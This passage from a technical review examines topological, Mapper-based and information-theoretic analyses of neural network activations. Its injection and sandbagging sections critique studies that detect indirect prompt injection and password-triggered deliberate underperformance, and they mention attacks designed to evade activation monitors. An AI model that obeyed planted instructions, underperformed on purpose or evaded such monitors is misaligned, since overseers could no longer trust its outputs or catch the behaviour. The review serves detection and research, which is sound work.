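HalluZig and CodeTD both work when they use the attention of a different model from the one that wrote the text. On summaries by Llama-2-7B, HalluZig scored 0.73 with that model's own attention, 0.73 with Llama-2-13B's and 0.74 with Mistral-7B's. In the CodeTD experiments, Magicoder's attention gave the best detection for most of the models that wrote code. If another model's attention works just as well, the signal may reflect how well the text fits its prompt, which any similar model can detect, rather than an error inside the model that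 wrote it. This is not a problem for detection, but it weakens the claim that these methods expose the reasoning behind a hallucination.

All the attention maps in these three studies come from open models released in 2023 and 2024, the largest with 34 billion parameters. The methods need access to attention weights, which providers of closed models do not normally offer. It remains unclear whether the signals also appear in current models.

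An uncertainty score takes less computation, but it also misses some cases. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, the entropy of the next-token distribution separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a ROC AUC of 0.757 across four models. For citations the signal reversed, with the models more certain when inventing a reference than when recalling a real one. In barcodes computed from attention heads in the same paper, the total length of the bars for connected pieces averaged 2.3 for common facts and 8.1 for plausible fabrications. These averages compare different kinds of question, and the paper reports no detection score for them. It presents the topology as an illustration because entropy alone is enough for its argument.

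### Injected instructions

Manipulated inputs pose a different problem, since the model's answer may look normal. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document that the model will read while doing another task. Fay and colleagues compared clean and manipulated inputs in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They summarised each subsample of 4,096 activations with 41 barcode statistics, dropped the statistics that largely duplicated others, and trained a logistic regression on the rest. The regression separated clean from manipulated subsamples perfectly at every layer tested in all six models.

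Manipulated inputs usually gave fewer and larger features. Pieces merged at greater distances, and there were fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, clean subsamples had about 155 more loops on average than manipulated ones. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", which is slightly confusing because the activations lie further apart.

The pattern has exceptions. The loop count reversed in the last layer of Phi-3-mini and had no consistent direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Larger merging distances were the most consistent sign, appearing in all six models. Manipulated inputs contain an extra task, so their more varied content could explain some of this wider spread.

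### Judging sets and judging single inputs

The topological classifier earned its perfect score on sets of 4,096 activations, each known to be all clean or all manipulated. It did not classify individual inputs, so the score is less remarkable than it sounds.

Pooling inputs makes the task far easier. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve for each kind of input, with averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies single inputs correctly 52% of the time. The average of 4,096 independent inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same threshold classifies sets of that size correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Almost any consistent difference, topological or not, would give near-perfect results with sets this large.

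The linear methods that Fay and colleagues used for comparison were almost perfect, even though they had to judge one activation at a time, which is harder. On Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups, was right 99.5% of the time at layer 1 and 100% at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Logistic regression was right 87% of the time at layer 1, 99.5% at layer 8 and 100% after that. The topology has no demonstrated advantage as a detector here. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the two conditions well, and present the topology as a description of how the conditions differ.

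The test subsamples were also not really new, because most of the inputs behind a test barcode had already contributed to barcodes used for training. Drawing 64 subsamples of 4,096 takes 262,144 draws from a collection of about 62,000 inputs covering both conditions, so each input appears in several subsamples.

In later layers of Mistral 7B, subsamples of only 100 activations were enough for perfect classification. A security team might check batches of recent traffic this way, but the inputs it most needs to find are a few manipulated ones among thousands of clean ones, and these would hardly change an average merging distance.

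Fay and colleagues' other method, which plots neurons by their values in two layers, does produce a barcode for each input. In Mistral 7B, the total persistence of loops was higher for clean inputs in early layers, but higher for manipulated inputs from about layer 12. Shuffling the neurons removed the difference, so it depends on which neuron is which. Total persistence also tended to vary most across all inputs in the layers where the two groups differed most (a rank correlation of 0.78), which could help someone choose layers without labels. But these differences are between averages over 1,000 inputs of each kind, and in Phi-3 the difference did not change direction between layers.

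A small extra test used attacks that people designed to evade defences, including one that monitors activations. The attack cloud had 4 loops and the clean cloud had 12, but the attack cloud also started with fewer pieces (50 against 64), and a cloud with fewer points tends to have fewer loops. The average merging distance fell from 55.4 to 51.7 when it was expected to rise, although the median did rise. The test is weak evidence of robustness because it had only one cloud for each condition and a model generated the clean examples.

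### Models trained to underperform

Fay and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again separated the two states perfectly, but only one state had the password in its prompts, so the classifier may have detected the password instead of the underperformance.

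The direction of the change was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In Llama 3, loops appeared at greater distances when the model was underperforming, in line with the injection results. In Mistral, this held only in the first two layers measured. By the last layer, loops appeared at a distance about 14.6 greater when the model was answering properly, so treating larger features as a sign of manipulation would give the wrong result there.

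Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret individual loops. The result that comes closest to explaining behaviour does not use barcodes. For each input, they found the 30 nearest neighbours in a layer and divided the variance outside the neighbours' main direction by the variance along it. Compared with clean inputs, this ratio was higher in the middle layers when the model carried out or ignored an injected instruction, and lower when it refused. This connects the geometry to what the model did next, though they chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest gap between clean and manipulated inputs.

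## Drawing graphs of representations and explanations with Mapper

A barcode records that a loop or a gap exists, but not which inputs form it. Mapper, an algorithm that Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, is less exact but keeps track of the inputs. It summarises a point cloud as a graph in which each node is a cluster of points and each edge joins two clusters that share points. If the graph has a branch or a ring, researchers can inspect the inputs in its nodes. They have used Mapper to map a model's activations and to compare methods of explaining predictions.

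### Building a graph from twelve points

The twelve points on the clock face, with radius 1, are enough to show how Mapper works.

1. Choose a filter, a function that gives each point one number. Here the filter is height above the centre, which is 1 for 12 o'clock, 0 for 3 and 9, and −1 for 6.
2. Cover the range of the filter with overlapping intervals. Take three intervals of length 1.2: −1.5 to −0.3, −0.6 to 0.6, and 0.3 to 1.5.
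3. Cluster the points within each interval, using their full distances. With single-linkage clustering and a threshold of 0.6, the top interval has one cluster (10, 11, 12, 1, 2) and so does the bottom one (4 to 8). The middle interval has two, because 8, 9 and 10 are far from 2, 3 and 4.
4. Draw a node for each cluster and join clusters that have a point in common. Point 10 links the top cluster to the left one, 8 links left to bottom, 4 links bottom to right, and 2 links right to top.

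The result is a ring of four nodes, which matches the shape of the data. It depends on every choice along the way.

| Change to one setting | Resulting graph |
|---|---|
| None | Ring of four nodes |
| Shorten the intervals to 0.95, so they overlap by only 0.05 | Four separate nodes |
| Use a single interval | One node |
| Use many intervals, each shorter than 0.13 | Twelve separate pieces |
| Lower the clustering threshold to 0.5 | Twelve separate pieces |
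| Raise the clustering threshold to 1.8 | Chain of three nodes |
| Use distance from the centre as the filter | One node |

The number of intervals is called the resolution, and the overlap is also called the gain. If the overlap is more than half an interval, intervals two places apart also overlap. Points along a straight line can then produce triangles in the graph, which look like loops. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) leaves loops out of its analysis because small ones can be artefacts.

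Resolution matters just as much on real data. BERT is a transformer that computes each word's activation from the words on both sides of it. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it to label the roles of prepositions, then drew a Mapper graph of its final layer. With 20 intervals, words with three different labels formed one connected piece. With 50, one label separated from the other two, and with 80, all three were almost completely apart. Whether the model appears to separate these roles depends partly on the number of intervals.

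The last row of the table shows a problem that the choice of filter can cause. Most studies of activations use the length of the activation vector (its distance from the origin) as the filter. If a ring of activations is centred on the origin, all its points have the same filter value, so Mapper can reduce the whole ring to one node. A variant called ball Mapper avoids the problem by covering the cloud with balls of a fixed radius instead of using a filter, though the analyst still has to choose the radius.

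### Maps of a layer's activations

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, passed 300,000 photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and took the activation at one random position in each. They used the length of the activation vector as the filter and divided its range into 70 intervals, with overlaps of 20%, 30% or 50%. They clustered the activations with DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers.

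In one middle layer, a node of 381 activations led to two branches. Images along one branch contained features resembling animal legs, and images along the other contained human faces. The node where the branches met included images of rugby players and elephants, which had both kinds of feature. The same activations were scattered across plots made with t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

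The researchers checked whether the split was real by comparing the activations on the branches with about 86,000 others from the surrounding region. The branch activations formed clusters separable from their neighbours. But Mapper had already selected these points for being close together, so the result is stronger evidence for the clusters than for the branching. It also doesn't show that the split would appear in a different sample of images. Rathore and colleagues leave that question open and warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want to see.

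Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *TopoBERT*, followed BERT through fine-tuning on the preposition task and gave each node a purity score:

purity = 1 − H(labels in the node) / H(labels spread evenly)

A node with a single label scores 1, and a node with all the labels in equal numbers scores 0. When there are many labels, a mixed node can still score high. With 40 labels, a node split evenly between two of them scores about 0.81.

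Purity rose mostly in the higher layers. At layer 9, average purity had a correlation of 0.93 with validation accuracy during fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off during training will be strongly correlated.

A better test used individual validation examples. The researchers attached each one to the node containing its nearest training example, then used the purity of that node to predict whether the model would label the example correctly. The model was right on about 80% of all the examples, and on a higher share of those that the method marked as safe. The researchers compared the method only with assuming that the model is always right, so it is unclear whether purity adds anything to the model's own confidence.

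### Language models that describe the nodes

Mapper itself is fast. For 27,504 words, each with an activation of 768 numbers, Yan and colleagues needed about two seconds on a laptop. Reading the resulting nodes takes people much longer, so they built a system in which GPT-4o writes the descriptions and helps test them. For a node, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the sentences in the node, with the word of interest marked in each, and writes a summary of up to 50 words and three keywords.
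2. It then writes five altered versions of each sentence, replacing one other word or rephrasing the sentence around the marked word.
3. The system computes the marked word's activation in each altered sentence. It keeps an altered sentence only if this activation is closer to the node's members, on average, than they are to each other.
4. GPT-4o summarises the altered sentences that remain. The system turns both summaries into vectors with a small separate model, and the cosine between the vectors is the consistency score.

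Similar procedures describe edges, paths and whole connected pieces. In the fine-tuned BERT, for example, the word "since" appeared at layer 1 in nodes that mixed its causal and temporal uses. At layer 6, a path connected the two uses, and GPT-4o's description of that path had a consistency score of 0.8. By layer 12, the two uses were in separate connected pieces of the graph.

The consistency score is a weak test of a description. Step 3 discards the altered sentences that leave the node, so the score mainly measures whether GPT-4o describes similar sentences in similar words. A vague summary can easily score well. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that high consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. A stricter test would be whether someone given only the summary could tell the node's sentences from those of neighbouring nodes.

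Their evaluation consisted of case studies and sessions with six experts, who ranged from a master's student to postdoctoral researchers. None had used Mapper before. Each had a short tutorial, 10 minutes of free exploration and 20 minutes of tasks. The experts consulted descriptions 26 times. They confirmed the description in 19 cases, rejected it in 3 and remained undecided in 2. The other 2 cases had no reported outcome.

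In the table of episodes, experts agreed less often when they had already formed a specific interpretation of their own, confirming 4 of 7 descriptions, compared with 15 of 19 when they had only a general idea or none. The numbers are too small to establish a difference, but agreement from someone with no prior view is weak evidence that a description is right.

One rejected description had a consistency score of 0.92. It contrasted a group of words about "abundance or lack" with another about "scarcity", a distinction the expert could not interpret. He had thought one group concerned island countries and the other mainland ones, but he reconsidered when he went back to the sentences and found islands in both groups.

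The study had no comparison group using another tool, such as an ordinary list of clusters. It also covered only models that read text in both directions, like BERT. Yan and colleagues leave models that generate text, such as Llama and GPT, for future work.

### Comparing explanation methods

Two feature-attribution methods may use different scales or different numbers of scores, which makes their outputs hard to compare directly. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the shapes of the outputs instead. Its method, GALE, applies to models that choose between two classes.

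Each input becomes a point whose coordinates are its attribution scores, and the filter is the model's predicted probability of one class. Inputs with similar predictions and similar explanations therefore share a node. If a model rejects some loan applicants for low income and others for missed payments, applicants with a high predicted risk may form two branches.

GALE then computes a persistence diagram from the graph. Each node enters at the average predicted probability of its inputs, and an edge enters once both its nodes are present, so the births and deaths of pieces and loops are probabilities instead of distances. A second sweep, from high probability to low, gives an endpoint to features that would otherwise never end. The bottleneck distance between two diagrams measures how much the explanation methods differ. This distance cannot exceed 0.5, because every bar lies between 0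 and 1 and an unpaired bar counts as half its length.

Xenopoulos and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP explanations of a small neural network on 14 data sets. They also included explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. These contributions serve as the explanation.

| Data set | LIME to SHAP | EBM to LIME | EBM to SHAP |
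|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic) | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Spirals (synthetic) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Breast cancer | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bank marketing | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| German credit | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The distance between LIME and SHAP was never more than 0.12, while distances to EBMs reached 0.45, close to the maximum. But an EBM is a separately trained model, and its scores explain its own predictions, not those of the neural network. The large distances could therefore come from differences between the models as much as from differences between the explanations. EBMs can also score pairs of features, but switching this off had no clear effect on the distances.

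### Tuning the graph and testing GALE

The settings of the graph affect these distances, so Xenopoulos and colleagues chose them by bootstrapping. For each combination of resolution, overlap and clustering threshold, they drew 100 random resamples of the explanations and rebuilt the graph each time. They then looked for a combination that gave few separate pieces and a small bottleneck distance between the original and resampled diagrams. They summarised the resamples by the values that only 5% exceeded.

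LIME is partly random, so GALE was tested on 30 runs of LIME on several data sets to see whether its results held steady. On the diabetes data, the tuned graphs had 4.3 separate pieces on average, compared with 36.4 for graphs with fixed settings. The distances from one run to all the others added up to an average of 0.38 with tuning and 2.70 without, or about 0.01 and 0.09 for each pair of runs.

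By the same calculation, two runs of LIME on the circles data were about 0.065 apart on average, even with tuning. That is more than half of 0.12, the largest difference between LIME and SHAP.

Because coarse graphs tend to be stable and well connected, tuning can also favour settings that remove the details on which two methods differ.

Two further experiments had known answers. In one, inputs had five features, and the correct label was 1 if any feature was exactly zero. The researchers applied three attribution methods that compare an input with a neutral reference, called a baseline, and tried each method with five baselines. An all-zero baseline is a bad choice here because zero determines the label and so isn't neutral. When results were averaged over 20 such data sets, the three sets of explanations that used this baseline were clearly separated from the other twelve.

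The other experiment varied how many features LIME could include in an explanation. Only four of the six features affected the correct answer. The diagrams changed as the number rose from two to four, then stayed the same for five and six, so GALE correctly indicated that four features were enough.

Both results show that GALE can detect a real difference. Xenopoulos and colleagues go further and advise caution about explanations that deviate strongly from the consensus. That advice worked in the baseline experiment because most of the baselines were reasonable, but if most had been bad in the same way, a good baseline would have been the outlier.

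### What a distance of zero leaves open

Mapper uses only the filter values and the distances between explanations, so two methods can attribute predictions to different features and still produce the same graph. Suppose a model has two features and predicts a probability p for each input. Method A gives the scores (p − 0.5, 0) and method B gives (0, p − 0.5), so A credits only the first feature and B only the second. The distance between the explanations of any two inputs is the same under both methods, so GALE builds identical graphs, and the distance between the graphs is zero. Reversing the sign of every score would not change the graph either, although it would turn evidence for a class into evidence against it.

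An uninformative explanation method can produce the same graph as a good one. If a method gives every input the same scores, each interval of predicted probability contains one cluster, and the graph is a line from low to high probability. Any method whose explanations change gradually with the prediction can produce the same line.

Agreement between the methods is also limited evidence that they are faithful to the model. LIME and the version of SHAP in these experiments both estimate their scores from altered copies of the input, so they can make the same errors. Xenopoulos and colleagues expected the two to agree for a similar reason. To find out whether a highly scored feature matters to the model, researchers have to intervene on it, for example by removing it.

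### Tracing a disagreement to a feature

*MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by linking GALE's graphs to the underlying data. It displays two graphs side by side. When a user selects some nodes, it shows the inputs inside them, the distribution of each feature and the scores from both explanation methods. To save time, it uses bootstrapping only to choose the resolution, setting the overlap to 40% and estimating the clustering threshold from random subsamples.

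They tested it on a neural network that predicts whether credit applicants will repay, using seven attribution methods. Five of them, including LIME and SHAP, gave similar line-shaped graphs, and their attribution scores showed the same four most important features. The graph for vanilla gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with each feature, had one loop, and the graph for SmoothGrad, a related method, had three.

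The loops came from one feature, the number of months since the applicant's last credit inquiry. Applicants with a recent inquiry, for whom the feature had a high score, were on one side of each loop, and those with an older inquiry, for whom it had a score near zero, were on the other. Both sides covered the same range of predicted probabilities, which is why the graph split and rejoined.

Earlier theoretical work explains the disagreement. The five methods that agree approximate the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, which is closer to a measure of contribution. They can therefore give a low score to a feature with a small value even when the output is very sensitive to it. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad approximate the gradient itself, which measures sensitivity. The advice to distrust deviations from the consensus would be misleading here, because the two outliers correctly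 measure a different quantity.

Solunke and colleagues interviewed three explainability experts after a guided demonstration of this example. The experts found the tool intuitive, though one who works mainly with SHAP saw little use for it in their routine. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure whether the tool helps people reach correct conclusions.

In another case study, Solunke and colleagues trained six models to predict whether adults in New York State had a job. One branch of one model's graph contained young people with cognitive difficulties. The model classified all of them as unemployed, although 10% had jobs. The researchers then counted errors for everyone in the test set with cognitive difficulties. Each model misclassified between 74% and about 95% of those who had jobs as unemployed. Only 14.5% of the people with cognitive difficulties had jobs, which makes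 such errors more likely, but the same pattern in a model used for lending or hiring decisions could amount to discrimination.

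## Estimating how much information a layer carries

The mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is measured in bits and, unlike barcodes and Mapper graphs, does not depend on how an analyst measures the distance between activations. In many networks, however, its exact value is the same at every layer, so it cannot show which layers keep more of the input.

### Why every layer can have the same mutual information

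Suppose a network processes 50,000 different images, all equally likely. An observer who doesn't know which image went in has log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, of uncertainty. If a layer gives every image a different activation, the activation identifies the image and removes all of this uncertainty. Writing X for the input and T for the layer's activation,

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 15.6 − 0 = 15.6 bits

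The result is the same for early and late layers, and before and after training. Two activations that differ by one part in a billion still count as different, so even a layer with very few neurons can carry the full 15.6 bits.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a layer using tanh or another strictly increasing function keeps all the information about a finite set of inputs for almost any choice of weights. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and the layer is infinite, because an exact real number can have infinitely many digits. ReLU networks can lose information, but only when every neuron in a layer gives two different inputs the same value.

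### The information bottleneck dispute

Tishby and colleagues had proposed that an ideal representation keeps what the input reveals about the label Y and discards the rest. Their information bottleneck principle minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets how much predicting the label counts. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to study a small tanh network that sorted 4,096 inputs into two classes. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts, they described a short "fitting" phase followed by a long "compression" phase, in which the layers lost information about the input but stayed informative about the label. They conjectured that compression explains why networks work well on new data. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU and saw only the fitting phase.

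The true mutual information in the tanh network could not have fallen. Both groups had sorted each neuron's output into bins and calculated the information from the bins. An example adapted from Goldfeld and colleagues shows the effect of binning on a single neuron. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. The neuron's output is tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows during training.

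| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Exact information | Bins of width 0.05 | Bins of width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 5 | −1.000, −1.000, −1.000, 0.998 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

With narrow bins, the estimated information rises and then falls, which looks like fitting followed by compression, but with wide bins it only rises. The exact value never falls, because the first three outputs in the last row still differ by tiny amounts. The binned value measures clustering, and it falls because the neuron has pushed the inputs of one class close together.

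Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every neuron's output so that mutual information itself would respond to clustering. The noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 barely changed the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier, which made about 50 errors on 10,000 images with or without it. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28, then fell from about epoch 80 as inputs of the same class clustered.

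Constraining the weights so that most neurons stayed away from the flat ends of tanh almost eliminated compression. The constrained network reached 98% accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed, and only the compressing network's loss on test data grew late in training. Compression is therefore not necessary for good performance on new data, though a comparison of two small networks cannot show how compression and performance are related in general. The amount of noise also affects the results, much as the width of the bins does. With more noise, clusters still formed but the information hardly fell.

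Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose neurons could take only a limited set of values, so they could calculate the information exactly without binning or adding noise. They found a fitting phase in every layer and compression in the output layer in all experiments. In the hidden layers, compression depended on the activation function.

The dispute over compression is only partly settled. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression using estimators that adapt to the network's activity. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) says researchers still debate whether observed compression comes from the estimator, the activation function or other details. Compression of some kind clearly occurs in some networks, but the evidence does not support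 the original conjecture that it explains generalisation.

### Binning and nearest neighbours

Binning quickly becomes unreliable as layers get wider. Ten bins for each of ten neurons make ten billion cells, so almost every one of 50,000 inputs may get a cell to itself. The estimate then stays near 15.6 bits whatever the layer does. Using only two bins per neuron on a digit classifier, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the estimate stayed near ln 10,000, the maximum for 10,000 images, at all layers and throughout training. Estimates of information about a label can be just as wrong. If every activation has its own cell, the cell identifies the label perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random.

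The Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) estimator uses distances to nearby points instead. Take N pairs (x, y), and define the distance between two pairs as the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y. For each pair, find the distance to its *k*th nearest neighbour. Then count the points closer than this in x alone, nₓ, and in y alone, n_y. If x and y are strongly related, points close in x are also close in y, and the counts are small. The estimate in nats is

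I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

This method needs no bins, but it depends on the choice of distance. The estimate also cannot exceed ψ(*N*) − ψ(*k*), because both counts include at least the *k* − 1 nearer neighbours. With *k* = 3 and *N* = 1,024 pairs, this limit is about 8.7 bits.

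*Collective is different* (2025), a study of how cells exchange information as they form patterns, checks the KSG estimator with a permutation test. Shuffling the samples of one variable keeps its distribution but breaks its link with the other variable, so the estimated mutual information should fall to about zero. The test works for any estimator and can detect the false information that fine bins produce.

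### Neural lower bounds

A third approach trains a network, called a critic, to give a high score f(x, y) to true pairs and a low score to mismatched ones. The InfoNCE estimator uses N pairs at a time:

I_NCE = average over i of log₂ [ e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

The sum in the InfoNCE denominator includes the true pair, so it is at least as large as the numerator. The fraction therefore cannot exceed N, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 10 bits for 1,024 samples. A layer that keeps 50,000 images distinct carries 15.6 bits, so this estimate would be at least 5.6 bits too low, however good the critic is.

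Another estimator, MINE, has no ceiling of this kind in its formula:

I ≥ average of f over true pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

The second average is hard to estimate because a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it, and a sample may contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that under some conditions the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators did not satisfy basic properties, including the data-processing inequality. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) calls existing estimators brittle.

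### A limit that applies to every method

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a small sample without strong assumptions about the data. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version with explicit constants. Let B be any number calculated from *n* samples of a distribution P and *n* samples of a distribution Q. If, for every P and Q, B is at most the KL divergence D(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ, then B is at most log *n* with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

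The reason is that a sample can easily miss a rare event that greatly reduces the divergence.

1. Make a new distribution Q′ that draws from P with probability 1/*n* and from Q otherwise.
2. Every outcome has at least 1/*n* of its probability under P, so D(P‖Q′) is at most log *n*.
3. The chance that *n* draws from Q′ all come from Q is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is at least 1/4 when *n* is 2 or more. Such a sample looks exactly like one from Q.
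4. If B exceeded log *n* more than 4δ of the time for Q, it would exceed log *n* more than δ of the time for Q′. That would break the guarantee.

Mutual information is a divergence, so the limit applies to it. It takes about 1,000 samples to guarantee that mutual information is at least 10 bits, and about 10³⁰ to guarantee that it is at least 100 bits. McAllester and Stratos also identified an error in an earlier proof that MINE needs far fewer samples. They suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies. This estimate can reach large values, but it may be too high or too low.

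### A stable estimate can still be wrong

In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) show how these problems affected their own earlier work on a protein language model, a network trained on protein sequences. They had asked whether the model loses information about complex interactions between mutations faster than information about simple ones. The first run gave a difference of −0.107, but a replication with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017. The sign also depended on how they formed mismatched pairs.

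For one layer and one set of mutations, the two runs had scored −0.064 and +0.623. The researchers ran the same code once on each of two machines with different graphics processors, and each machine exactly reproduced one of the scores. The machines also differed in other ways, so the processor may not have caused the difference.

They then tried other estimators. Two of the three gave stable results across random seeds. But when they planted a signal of known strength in artificial data with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, all the estimators recovered much less of it than they should have. A critic given the signal's direction recovered over 93%, so the signal was recoverable. Repeating an estimate with new seeds is therefore not enough to validate it. Planting a known signal in artificial data with the same number of dimensions and samples as the real data is a much better test.

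### Probes and usable information

It is often more useful to measure how much information a simple predictor can extract from a layer. A probe trained to predict a label Y from the activation T has an average loss on new examples, measured here in bits as the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. This loss cannot fall below H(Y|T), apart from sampling error, so

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss of the probe

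For two equally common labels, the label entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. If the probe's cross-entropy loss is 0.3 bits, the layer carries at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about the label.

A more powerful probe can give a tighter bound. But as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in 2020, a perfect probe would measure the true mutual information, which by the data-processing inequality is never higher for a layer than for the input. A perfect probe therefore cannot show what the model gains by processing the input.

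Xu and colleagues, also in 2020, offered a way out by making the limits of the predictor part of the definition. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers that output probabilities. Let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach or approach using the activation, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest they can approach without it. The usable information is

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

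If the family V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, V-information can be lower, and it can increase from one layer to the next.

An encrypted label illustrates the difference between mutual information and usable information. Let Y be a fair bit and K a random bit that serves as the key. Let C be 1 if Y and K differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a layer contains K and C. Together they determine Y, because Y is 1 exactly when K and C differ, so the mutual information between the layer and Y is 1 bit. But neither K nor C alone is related to Y. The best linear classifier therefore gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every input, so its loss is 1 bit and the usable information is zero.

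Suppose the next layer has two ReLU neurons with outputs max(0, K − C) and max(0, C − K). Their sum equals Y, so a linear classifier can now achieve a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

| Layer | Contents | Mutual information with Y | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | K and C | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second | max(0, K − C) and max(0, C − K) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C without the key | C | 0 bits | 0 bits |

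The same measure gives different values for the two labelled clock faces, which have the same Betti numbers and mutual information. A linear classifier can use 1 bit if label A fills one half of the ring and label B the other, but none if the labels alternate.

An estimate of usable information depends on the family of classifiers used, so a report has to name that family. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) explains that linear methods for removing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a model's activations protect only against linear probes, and that nonlinear probes can still recover the attribute. An estimate of zero for linear classifiers therefore does not mean that the information is gone.

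Probes also work well on recent reasoning models, which write out steps, or "thinking", before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe to predict from the first token's activation whether a model would eventually refuse a request. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was about 88%. If the two outcomes were equally common and the errors evenly split, the activation would carry at least 0.47 bits about the outcome before any visible thinking. The outcome rarely changed after about the first 20% of the thinking. The probe's accuracy shows that a predictor can use the information in the activation, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

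### Information peaks at "thinking" words

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the points in a chain of reasoning where activations are most informative about the correct answer. They estimated the dependence between the last layer's activation at each token the model generated and the activation that the correct answer produced in the same model. They counted a token as a peak if its estimate was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile.

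On 100 mathematics problems, peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of tokens in six models. Many fell on words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which the researchers call thinking tokens. In QwQ-32B, peaks fell more often on "To", "the", "we" and "Let". Related models not specially trained to reason had lower values on average and weaker peaks.

The estimator was the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, with a Gaussian kernel. HSIC tests whether samples that are similar in one variable are also similar in the other. It is essentially the top line of the CKA formula, with the similarity of two vectors given by

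exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Qian and colleagues chose σ by searching between 50 and 400.

HSIC and mutual information are different measures, although with a suitable kernel HSIC is zero exactly when mutual information is zero. Simai and colleagues explain that reversible changes to a variable do not affect mutual information, whereas HSIC depends on the kernel and bandwidth. HSIC values are not in bits, and a peak in HSIC need not be a peak in mutual information. Qian and colleagues proved that more mutual information allows a lower error rate, but this result does not apply to the plotted HSIC values. The theorems also concern the total information in all the tokens, so a peak that repeats information from earlier tokens adds nothing to that total.

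It is also unclear what counts as a sample. Measuring dependence requires many pairs, but each plotted value comes from one activation and one answer. The calculation probably treats the coordinates of the two vectors as samples. In that case, it measures whether the two vectors have similar patterns of values, not how well activations identify answers across problems.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the words

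Qian and colleagues tested the thinking tokens by setting their probability to zero during generation. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially, though it did not fall steadily as they banned more tokens. Banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. But a random token is usually much rarer than "So" or "Let", so a better control would have banned equally common tokens.

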